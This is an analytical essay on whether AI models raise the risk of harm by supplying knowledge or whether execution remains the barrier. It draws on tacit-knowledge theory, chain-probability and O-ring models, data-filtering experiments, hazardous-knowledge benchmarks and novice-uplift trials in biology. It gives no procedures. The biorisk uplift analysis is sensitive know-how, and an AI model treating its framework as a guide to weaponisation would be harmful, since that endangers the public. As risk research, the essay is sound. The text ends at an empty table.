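# Knowledge and execution: what separates knowing about a dangerous act from carrying it out

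## The question, and the kinds of knowledge involved

A medical student can learn from books how surgeons remove a gall bladder, pass a written test on the operation, and still be unable to perform it. Knowing and doing are only loosely related in the surgical studies cited here. *Virtual Reality Training Versus Blended Learning of Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a randomised trial with beginners in keyhole surgery, compared answers to a written question about working safely near the critical structures with scores on the matching step of a practical test. The correlation was 0.24, so the written answer accounted for about 6% of the variation in performance. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found a mixed relation between American surgical trainees' scores on the first part of the national licensing examination and their later success, even though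 some of the studies it covered measured success by further written examinations.

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from written text, and general text contains a good deal about dangerous subjects. A model that a company built to draft emails and explain homework may therefore also answer questions about disease, computer intrusion or propaganda. Whether such answers lead to harm depends on what was stopping people before. If they lacked information, a model that supplies it removes the obstacle. They may instead have lacked execution, meaning everything between having a correct plan and achieving its result: skill, materials, equipment, access, timing and coordination. The question is whether the obstacle is mostly missing information or missing execution.

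### Domain distance

Domain distance is how much a target activity differs from what developers trained or tested a model on. The greater the distance, the less a model's success in training or testing predicts its success at the target activity. For example, a good mark on a written anatomy exam is better evidence that someone will do well on another written anatomy exam than that they can perform an operation.

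The gap between knowing and doing matters for predicting danger. Developers test new models largely on written questions, because such tests are quick and cheap. If lack of information is the main obstacle to some kind of harm, then progress on general text is a warning, and a model that answers expert questions correctly has already removed most of the obstacle. If the obstacle is execution, scores can rise from mediocre to better than expert while the number of people able to do the harm hardly changes. Someone who treats the scores as a forecast will then raise the alarm too early. Worse, after a few false alarms that person may miss a change that does matter, such as a cheap machine that does the manual work.

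Both obstacles are usually present, and carrying out an act also requires knowledge. The surgeon's skill is a kind of knowledge, but not the kind the student found in the book.

### Tacit knowledge and its three types

Explicit knowledge is what someone can write down and a reader can use, such as a train timetable. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called what we cannot tell tacit knowledge. For example, people can recognise a familiar face at a glance but can describe it only in terms that would fit many other faces.

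Polanyi (1962) argued in *Tacit Knowing* that teaching does not overcome this. He granted that an instructor can break a skill into separate movements and describe each of them, and that this may help in training. But the pupil still has to discover how to put the movements together, which the teacher was not able to explain. In a medical example close to the one above, he held that textbook knowledge of symptoms is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside.

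Polanyi treated all this as one phenomenon. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied for decades how physicists learn from one another, divides it into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). A bicycle can illustrate all three.

**Weak tacit knowledge.** Collins calls the weak form of tacit knowledge relational. He considers it weak because it is the easiest form to put into words. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, he describes it as "tacit for no deep reason" and says it goes unspoken because someone is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. For example, a neighbour might lend out her bicycle and forget to mention that the chain slips in third gear, which she could have explained in one sentence.

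Even weak, or relational, tacit knowledge can be important. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser that American laboratories had already built. The scientists were trained physicists and had written instructions, but according to a passage quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, none succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who did succeed got some crucial part of the knowledge through personal contact. Collins later judged that much of what they had been missing was relational, so somebody could have written it down.

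Text or a labelled photograph can convey weak tacit knowledge once somebody records it. Conversation has an advantage over a fixed text because the learner can describe what went wrong and ask for the missing detail, though beginners often don't know what to ask. When AI developers report tests of "tacit knowledge", this is generally the type they can measure. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test on biological threats with questions that outsiders should find obscure, because answering them would require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. But any answer that fits into a multiple-choice option can be written down, so a high score is evidence about weak tacit knowledge and doesn't measure manual skill.

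**Somatic tacit knowledge.** Keeping one's balance on the bicycle is skill of the body, which people learn by practice. Polanyi worked out a formula for it. A rider who is tipping by an angle α at speed v has to steer a curve towards that side, with a radius r that follows

r ∝ v² / α.

So the knowledge has been written down, but no human being can ride a bicycle by following it. Collins remarked that a robot with faster reactions might, and he therefore holds that science can in principle make somatic knowledge explicit. Written knowledge is little help to a human rider, who needs the skill in a form that a body can use.

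Text can name the movements in a physical skill, pictures can show the posture, and video can add order and timing. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments on learning by watching, with 2,225 people. The more often participants watched someone throw darts, do the moonwalk or play an online game, the more confident they became that they could do it too, but their performance did not improve. They learned which steps to take, but not how the steps feel. Video can still help someone who also practises. In a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), beginners both with and without access to language models rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Conversation can help as a coach does, by telling the learner what to correct, but the learner still has to put in the hours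 of practice.

**Collective tacit knowledge.** Besides balancing, a cyclist in traffic has to judge what drivers expect, which rules people bend and when a driver has left a gap for them, all of which vary from city to city. Collins locates this knowledge in society, like the rules of a language, and regards it as the strong form of tacit knowledge because nobody can foresee how to make it explicit. His other example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but deciding how much variation in the finished loaf is acceptable takes a judgement that belongs to the people who bake and eat bread.

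Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, describes society as groups within groups, from all the speakers of a language down to the specialists in one branch of physics. Each group has its own know-how, which newcomers acquire by joining in. A laboratory team or a weapons programme is such a group, and it can have know-how that no single member has.

People acquire this type of knowledge mainly through long conversation within the group. Collins holds that thorough immersion in a group's talk can make an outsider indistinguishable from a member in a test conducted only through conversation. That is a reason for caution with such tests, since someone who passes one on plumbing may never have fitted a pipe.

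Language models have only partial access to this talk. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that early scientific know-how lives in speech within closed circles of experts, whereas models build on what people have written. Their main case is a paper that Collins sent to several gravitational-wave physicists. One of them said it was professionally done, but they all decided to ignore it, for reasons such as never having heard of the author or the journal and a style they associated with cranks. The argument is about access, which can change. A group that talks in chat channels and recorded meetings leaves text that a model could learn from. Collins and Thorne count email and messaging among colleagues as a continuation of conversation, and they say that future developments could undermine their case.

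The three types usually occur together, and Collins observes that they feel alike to the person who lacks them, because in each case the remedy seems to be spending time with someone who knows. This complicates measurement, because when a beginner fails at a practical task, we can't tell from the failure alone whether they lacked a single sentence that no one had written down or a month of practice.

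### Turning tutors' know-how into text

Researchers can test how much tacit knowledge can be put into text, at least in a favourable case. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They started with real chats between tutors and young schoolchildren. Each chat ended in a pupil's mistake and came with two replies, one by a novice tutor and one by an expert teacher. Earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed what they said into a three-step guide.

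Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the chats to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics and divided them into five groups. After exclusions, 456 participants remained. Each participant read their group's guidance, if it had any, and replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The outcome was the expert's average score minus the novice's for the same mistake.

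| Guidance for the novices | Participants | Expert score minus novice score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| Written by the model without seeing any chats | 85 | 0.482 |
| Drawn by the model from the chats, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
| The experts' own account | 87 | 0.429 |
| Drawn by the model from the chats, in any form | 91 | −0.088 |

Novices in the last group scored about the same as the experts, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.784 to 0.607) is too wide to establish that they were equal. They scored 0.517 points higher than the group given the experts' own account, a statistically significant difference. The experts evidently did something that they hadn't described in their interviews.

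Most of the advantage was in caring, where the two guides differed by 0.818 points; they did not differ significantly in usefulness. The second step in the model's guide was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, whereas the experts' guide included encouragement as one option in a long list. So the know-how the model recovered was of the weak type, something the experts could have said in a sentence but had not thought to stress. The scores also warrant some caution because the same model wrote the guide and marked the replies. A second model gave a similar pattern of scores, and when eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a rank correlation of 0.71) and less well on usefulness (0.54).

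Cho and colleagues also measured, on a small scale, how advice from another domain affects performance. They had GPT-4o answer the pupils itself, with advice for writing tutors in place of the mathematics guide. Quality fell by 0.26 to 0.59 points, depending on the advice, even though the two kinds of tutoring are closely related. Replacing the writing terms with mathematical ones recovered only part of the loss.

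Tutoring by chat is about as favourable a case for learning from a written record as one could choose. The expert only typed, so the record held everything the expert did, and the novice's performance was typed too. A written record of an operation captures far less of the surgeon's work, and the reader then has to operate by hand.

### A model that advises and a model that acts

The novice tutors illustrate one route from a model to an outcome, in which the model advises and a person acts. Anything the person lacks can still prevent the outcome. Researchers measure the model's effect as uplift, which is how much better people perform with an AI model than a comparison group does without it. The comparison group can usually search the internet, so a model that only repeats what a search would have found provides no uplift, however helpful it seems. Most such studies recruit novices, people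 with little or no training in the field tested. Hong and colleagues, who ran their trial in a wet lab (a laboratory for physical biological or chemical work), set the cutoff at two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques involved.

A person using a model can also fail to draw out everything the model can do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

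On the other route, the model acts itself. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins confuses a person's knowledge with the nature of the task, since a robot that rides a bicycle by Polanyi's formula leaves the human cyclist's knowledge as tacit as before. This philosophical distinction matters in practice here. The objection is right for the advising route, where only the person's knowledge counts. The acting route depends on whether a machine can do the task by some means of its own, and hardly at all on what any human can put into words.

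How much difference the second route makes depends on the kind of harm. An attack on a computer network consists largely of typed commands, so an agent doesn't need hands to carry it out. A persuasive message is also text, but it has no effect until people read it. To make something physical, an agent needs either laboratory machines it can control or people willing to follow its instructions. If it relies on people, it faces every obstacle of the advising route again.

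## Why better knowledge may change the outcome a lot or a little

How much good advice changes the outcome depends on how knowledge combines with everything else that a task requires. The simplest assumption is that the task is a chain of steps, that every step must succeed, and that success at one step has no bearing on the chance of success at another. The chance of completing the task is then a product:

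P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

Here P is the chance of completing the whole task, n is the number of steps, and p1 to pn are the chances of succeeding at each step. P falls quickly as steps are added. Someone who succeeds nine times out of ten at each of ten steps completes the whole task only about 35% of the time.

### Restoring an old engine

Suppose a beginner wants to restore a tractor engine that has stood in a barn for forty years. The probabilities below are invented.

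| Step | What it mainly requires | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what is wrong | Knowledge | 0.5 |
| Choose the right repairs and their order | Knowledge | 0.5 |
| Get the replacement parts | Execution | 0.9 |
| Free the seized pistons without cracking anything | Execution | 0.2 |
| Refit and adjust the moving parts by hand | Execution | 0.3 |

These multiply to 0.0135, so the beginner has a 1.35% chance of getting a running engine. If an excellent adviser raises both knowledge steps to 0.95, the chance rises to 4.9%. Even perfect knowledge of those two steps would raise it only to 5.4%, the product of the three execution steps.

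A skilled mechanic with a good workshop might have a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of the three execution steps. If this mechanic knows as little about old tractors as the beginner does, the same advice has a much larger effect.

| Restorer | Knowledge steps at 0.5 | Knowledge steps at 0.95 | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1.35% | 4.9% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Mechanic | 18% | 66% | 3.6 | 48 |

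The ratio is the same in both rows because the execution steps multiply the old and new figures equally and cancel out. Researchers call this ratio of two groups' success rates a risk ratio. The advice gives both restorers a 3.6-fold uplift, but it would produce about 35 extra running engines among 1,000 beginners and about 476 among 1,000 mechanics.

If the chain formula holds, the ratio is the same for different groups, so a trial with mechanics would predict the ratio for beginners. The gain in percentage points differs between groups, but it determines how many more people succeed. When very few people finish in either group, as can happen in laboratory trials with novices, one or two extra successes can change the ratio a lot.

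Estimating the size of a risk therefore requires the starting rate, the number of people who try and the damage a success would do, as well as the x-fold uplift. Quantitative risk analysis, as Paté-Cornell describes it, computes both the probability of a failure and its consequences. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) examined what capability test results imply about overall risk, and he stated the improvement he considered in percentage points.

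### Kremer's O-ring theory

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of firms and wages on the same product. Its name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the sealing rings called O-rings, malfunctioned at the temperature on the day of the launch. Kremer's formula for expected output is

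E(y) = k^α × (q1 × q2 × ... × qn) × n × B.

In this formula, k is capital, and the exponent α sets how strongly capital affects output. The number of tasks is n, and B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, if everyone works perfectly. The q values multiplied together in brackets are the chain. Each q is a worker's skill at one task, measured as the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who ruins one product in twenty or someone who always takes 5% off the value, so the formula also covers tasks that people can do badly without failing outright.

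Kremer assumes that quantity can't substitute for quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. By the same logic, a beginner with unsteady hands gains little from consulting five manuals instead of one.

The formula also implies that improving one task helps most when the others already go well, because the improvement is multiplied by all the other terms. The same rise at a knowledge step is worth 13.5 times as much to the mechanic as to the beginner. Kremer used this property to explain why firms match skilled people with other skilled people, and why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. He granted that each of these patterns may have several causes, but argued for the formula because it fits many of them at once.

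Weak steps reduce output by a correspondingly large amount. In one of Kremer's examples, halving every worker's skill at two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75%, however good people are at everything else.

### Trying again

Most people who fail at something can try again. If the chance of success is P on each try, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − P)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

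1 − (1 − P)^k.

For the beginner with the engine, this gives:

| Number of tries | Original knowledge | Better knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4% | 14% |
| 50 | 49% | 92% |

Four tries with the original knowledge give a 5.3% chance of success, slightly more than one try with the better knowledge. Fast feedback and easy retries can therefore raise the chance of success as much as better knowledge does. They also reduce the advantage of better knowledge, which after fifty tries multiplies the chance of success by only 1.9. A programmer can make fifty tries in an afternoon by changing a line and rerunning the program, but a restorer who cracks the engine block may not have another engine to work on.

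It matters a great deal whether feedback comes during the work or only at the end. Kremer's example of early feedback is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable.

Suppose the beginner finds out only at the end whether the engine runs. With the original knowledge, success then takes 1/0.0135 or about 74 complete attempts on average, which is 370 steps of work. If the beginner can instead test each step as soon as it is done and repeat only that step, the average is

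1/0.5 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.2 + 1/0.3 ≈ 13 steps.

Better knowledge would save only about two of the thirteen. The calculation assumes that a failed step damages nothing, but in Kremer's own model of work done in stages, a mistake destroys the piece, so early inspection saves only the work that people would have wasted on it afterward.

### Long chains and sudden changes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the chain formula to study how long a task a language model can finish. Its analysis starts from the assumption that a model has the same accuracy p at every step and never corrects an error. The number of steps H that it can complete with a success rate of s is then

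H = ln s / ln p.

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. A model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693 steps, yet the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. The formula behind these figures is only an approximation, because experiments in the same paper found that accuracy changes over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. Long runs of similar steps are also more typical of an agent working on a computer, as in simulated network attacks, than of a person working by hand.

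Sudden changes can also come from people's decisions about when to use a model. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a firm that can give an AI system several steps in a row and have a worker check only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI starts the run again. The expected working time is therefore t/P, where t is the time needed to instruct the AI and check its work once, and P is the chance that the whole run succeeds.

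In one of their examples, a step takes 8 units of time by hand. An AI attempt takes 6 units of the worker's time and succeeds 70% of the time, so using the AI for a single step takes an average of 6/0.7, or about 8.6, units, and the firm does the work by hand. If the AI attempts two such steps in a row, the attempt still takes 6 units but succeeds only 49% of the time. That averages 6/0.49, or about 12.2, units, compared with 16 by hand, so the firm gives both steps to the AI. The firm makes this switch when the AI's success rate per step passes about 61%. An improvement from 40% to 60% therefore doesn't change how the firm works, but a further gain of two points moves both steps to the AI.

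Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in data on ordinary jobs, where AI was more likely to carry out a step if it also carried out the neighbouring steps. The reasoning also applies outside paid work, to anyone deciding whether a project is worth starting. A beginner might start work on the engine if they expect to need 21 attempts, but probably won't if they expect to need 74.

### Where the simple chain breaks

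The retry formula assumes that attempts are independent, but people repeat their mistakes. Someone who has misread the manual will fail on the fiftieth try for the same reason as on the first. In the extreme case, 4.9% of beginners succeed every time and the others never do, so the success rate is still 4.9% after fifty tries. An adviser who can spot the repeated mistake then helps far more than the formula suggests.

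People who are good at one step are also often good at others. Suppose half of all beginners can free the pistons and half can adjust the moving parts. A quarter of beginners can do both if the two skills are unrelated, but half can if the same people have both skills. Multiplying a group's average success rates at each step therefore tends to understate how many of its members will finish. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that the effect of a better machine on inequality depends partly on how workers' skills at different tasks are correlated. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) treats a systematic accounting of how events depend on one another as part of any risk analysis.

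Knowledge can also improve execution, for example by saving time, and then even the ratio of 3.6 is wrong. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. If an adviser saves the engine's restorer weeks of reading, and the restorer spends them practising on scrap pistons, the chance of freeing the real ones might rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The overall chance would then be 9.7% instead of 4.9%, and the uplift would be 7.2-fold.

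Sometimes one step can replace another. The restorer could pay a workshop to free the pistons. If the workshop succeeds 90% of the time, the overall chance with good advice rises from 4.9% to 22%, a larger gain than the advice brought. Kremer discussed a related exception, in which quantity makes up for quality because a critical task has a backup, such as a second pilot on an aeroplane. If each pilot has a 90% chance of coping alone and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one copes is 99%.

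The number of steps in a task depends partly on how the analyst divides it. Kremer pointed out that one can describe a waiter as doing a single task with a q of 0.97, or as taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill, each with a q of about 0.99. The result is the same as long as the probabilities change with the description. An analyst who keeps dividing a task into finer steps but rates each one only "likely", at 0.8, can make almost anything look impossible, because twenty such steps multiply to about 1%.

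### When many people try

Even if each person has only a small chance of success, some will succeed if enough people try. Among 1,000 beginners with a 1.35% chance each, 13 or 14 would on average get their engines running. When a harm needs only one success, the number of people trying matters as much as each person's chance. These people also differ greatly in skill and resources.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain model to ask whether deliberate biological attacks are a greater risk from the many actors with few resources or from the few with a great deal of power. They assumed that power follows a power-law distribution, in which very many actors have little and a handful have a lot. An actor must pass N independent steps, and the chance of passing each one rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest actors to near one for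 the strongest. If the steps are equally difficult, the expected number of successes at a given level of power x is proportional to

f(x) × s(x)^N,

where f(x) is the share of actors at that level and s(x) is their chance of passing one step. Large numbers favour the weak, but the exponent N punishes them for every additional step.

Suppose 1,000 beginners and 10 mechanics each try to restore an engine, and each beginner has a 0.5 chance of getting any given step right, while each mechanic has a 0.95 chance. If the restoration takes ten steps, the beginners can expect about one success in total and the mechanics about six. If it takes five, the beginners can expect about 31 and the mechanics about eight. Halving the number of steps therefore adds about two successes for the mechanics and 30 for the beginners, whose share of all successes goes from a small minority to a large majority.

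Sandberg and Nelson drew two conclusions from their model. If an attack occurred, the perpetrator would probably be highly powered, even though low-powered actors are far more numerous. But if fewer steps were needed, low-powered actors could quickly become the likelier source. Both conclusions are about who would be responsible for an attack, not how likely one is. They also depend on assumed distributions and on the steps being independent. If skill carried over from one step to the next, a long chain of steps would reduce the chance of success by less than the model implies.

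In Sandberg and Nelson's model, the hardest step limits actors most. A tool that makes an easy step easier therefore changes little, even if many beginners use it. Raising the chance of completing a step from 0.9 to 1 multiplies the overall chance of success by only 1.1, while raising it from 0.2 to 1 multiplies the overall chance by five. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that prevention should keep the steps difficult enough and make sure nobody can easily bypass them.

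## What carries over through text: knowledge and planning

The adviser in the engine example raised the beginner's chance of success at each knowledge step from 0.5 to 0.95. A language model can do the same only if it has learned specialist knowledge from general text and a beginner can get that knowledge from it and turn it into a workable plan. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in biology, using tasks whose inputs and outputs are text.

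### General ability and hazardous knowledge

Among the models of 2024, those that did well on general tests also knew more about dangerous subjects. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests, in areas such as mathematics, logic and common sense, into a single measure of capability. It compared this measure with the models' scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose questions are related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves.

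| Subject of the questions | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with computing used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Computer security | −0.860 | −0.857 |

The figures are negative only because Ren and colleagues scored WMDP for safety, so a model that knew less scored higher. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. A model's general ability therefore predicted its hazardous knowledge about as well as a student's mathematics score on one of these tests predicts their score on the other.

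The correlation doesn't explain where the knowledge came from. Developers who spend more on computing usually also train their models on more text, including more specialist text, so broader training data and better reasoning tend to go together. Skill at taking tests can also raise the score. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

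### Training without the specialist text

Researchers can test whether a model learned its answers from specialist text or reasoned them out. They train two models in the same way, but filter the specialist text out of one model's training data. If the filtered model still answers specialist questions, it must have worked out the answers from more general knowledge. If it fails, the other model probably got its answers from the specialist text.

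Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical text from the training data but kept related material such as biology. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the American licensing exam, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. Training on biology was therefore not enough for the models to work out the medical answers.

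Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. The gap should have shrunk as models grew if general reasoning could replace specialist reading.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the experiment on biology related to weapons. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The stronger of their two filters removed any document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In one version of the test, the models assessed each possible answer separately so that they couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but their common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology were intact.

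A third experiment, at Anthropic, had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering lowered a model's hazardous-knowledge score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to remove, and harmful documents are hard to identify. One of the team's three filters raised the score slightly.

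Specialist knowledge is hard to filter out partly because it also appears in ordinary documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English documents that contained French phrases. In their own experiment, removing whole medical documents set the largest model back about 30-fold in computing, compared with 7,000-fold for removing individual pieces of text.

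Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how much general learning contributes by itself in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a language model learns from sequences of words. They left proteins from viruses out of the training data, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of small changes to a protein, using the rank correlation between the predictions and laboratory measurements.

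As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones improved by 0.196 on viral proteins and the filtered ones by 0.071. The filtered models therefore got 36% of the improvement (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) without having seen that category, compared with 99% on all other proteins. Some learning carried over from one kind of protein to another, but most of the improvement required examples of the kind tested. The 36% is approximate because most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and nobody knows whether the same share would apply to text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers took part in the study, described the filtering in October 2026 as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable.

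These experiments suggest that models learn specialist facts mostly from specialist text. They pick up these facts in general training because general text includes a lot of specialist text. The correlations from 2024 therefore describe models whose developers had left that material in, and a developer who removed it could build a model with good general scores but poor knowledge of hazardous subjects.

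General training enables a model to use a fact once it has it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web might find such passages itself. But O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would probably add little in that case.

They also suggest why filtering works for knowledge but has not reliably prevented toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. A developer can withhold a scientific fact because it is precise and appears in a small share of documents, but a model can produce abusive language without any particular fact.

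The language models studied by Rathi and Radford and by O'Brien and colleagues were small, and O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs on single questions, without search or long reasoning. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable and might work out some things that the small ones could only have learned by reading. The widening gaps in medicine and proteins are evidence against this, but only over the range of model sizes tested.

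### Scores above the expert baseline

Leading models now answer specialist questions better than most specialists do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models were well below the biology baseline in 2022, passed it in early 2024 and exceeded it by up to 60% in relative terms in 2025, which puts the best model's score at about 61%.

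The most recent results come from SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. It did equally well on a revised version that offers fewer shortcuts, so exam technique probably explains little of the lead. SecureBio tested a variant supplied by OpenAI with some of the safeguards disabled, and left out questions that the model refused. The score therefore reflects what the model knows, not how much help an ordinary customer would get.

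The score was only about three points above that of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biology. SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological capabilities. At this level, a newer flagship model doesn't necessarily know more in every specialty, whereas Ren and colleagues found a closer link between model progress and knowledge among the much weaker models of 2024.

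An expert baseline is also lower than the best experts could do. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of novices also used the Virology Capabilities Test, report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. A virologist working on a real problem can spend a week on it and consult colleagues.

The tests measure different kinds of knowledge. WMDP consists of textbook-style questions on hazardous subjects, whereas the Virology Capabilities Test covers practical know-how that seldom appears in print (weak tacit knowledge). A high score on the virology test is evidence of that know-how but not of manual skill. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that most published multiple-choice tests on biological risk went out of date within a few years, as models improved from mostly below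 expert level in early 2023 to nearly perfect scores. Epoch AI also doubts the realism of another test, in which models look for errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory instructions, because someone planning to do the work could look up the correct version.

Planning requires more than answering separate questions, because the parts of a plan have to fit together. AISI asked models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and scored the protocols from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant something essential was missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed a selection of them in a wet lab. The models could tailor a protocol to the reader's level of knowledge in seconds, which takes a human expert several hours. The same generation of models could do parts of a multi-step design task on a computer but struggled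 to finish it.

### Novices working with a model

Access to an expert model doesn't automatically make a beginner an expert. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who could use several leading models of mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47 people had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computer task, either with the models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

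Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 12 percentage points, or 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

The novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight benchmarks, and they outscored experts on three of the four that had an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts.

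The exception was a long virology task on which the novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone doing this task had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' main advantage, because the novices only had to interpret the information, not find it. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from the models' help in finding information. But the evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

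On most benchmarks, models alone scored higher than novices using models. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard general questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of those questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

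The novices seem to have lost marks partly by trusting the models too little. About 83% of those with models tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to make of differing answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This makes sense on a test where the model is usually more accurate than the novice, but in a real project a novice also has to recognise when the model is wrong.

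Novices also weren't good at recognising their own mistakes. When those with models said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. Models made confidence a somewhat better guide to accuracy, but they also made people more confident overall. Someone certain of a wrong answer has no reason to check it before building the rest of the plan on it.

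*Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter essay drafted with AI assistance, criticises the study for leading with the 4.16 figure. It argues that a rise from 5% to 17% leaves novices with little competence, and that only the long virology task, on which models gave no clear advantage, came close to testing dangerous capabilities. It also disputes the significance of the finding that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, since most of the questions were harmless and gave the safeguards little to block.

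The first criticism is fair, because a ratio from a low starting rate sounds more impressive than the change it describes. But 17% is better than it looks, because experts also got most of the questions wrong on the benchmarks they took. A novice who reaches expert level on a very hard test has learned a lot but can still expect to be wrong most of the time. If every step of a plan must be right, that error rate matters at least as much as the knowledge gained.

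### From answers to written plans

AISI also tested whether non-experts could write a complete protocol for a difficult task in virology. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who used only the internet. Writing a protocol is closer to real planning than answering separate questions, because a protocol fails if it lacks anything essential.

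How many more people succeed depends on the starting rate, as these invented rates show:

| Success rate with the internet only | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
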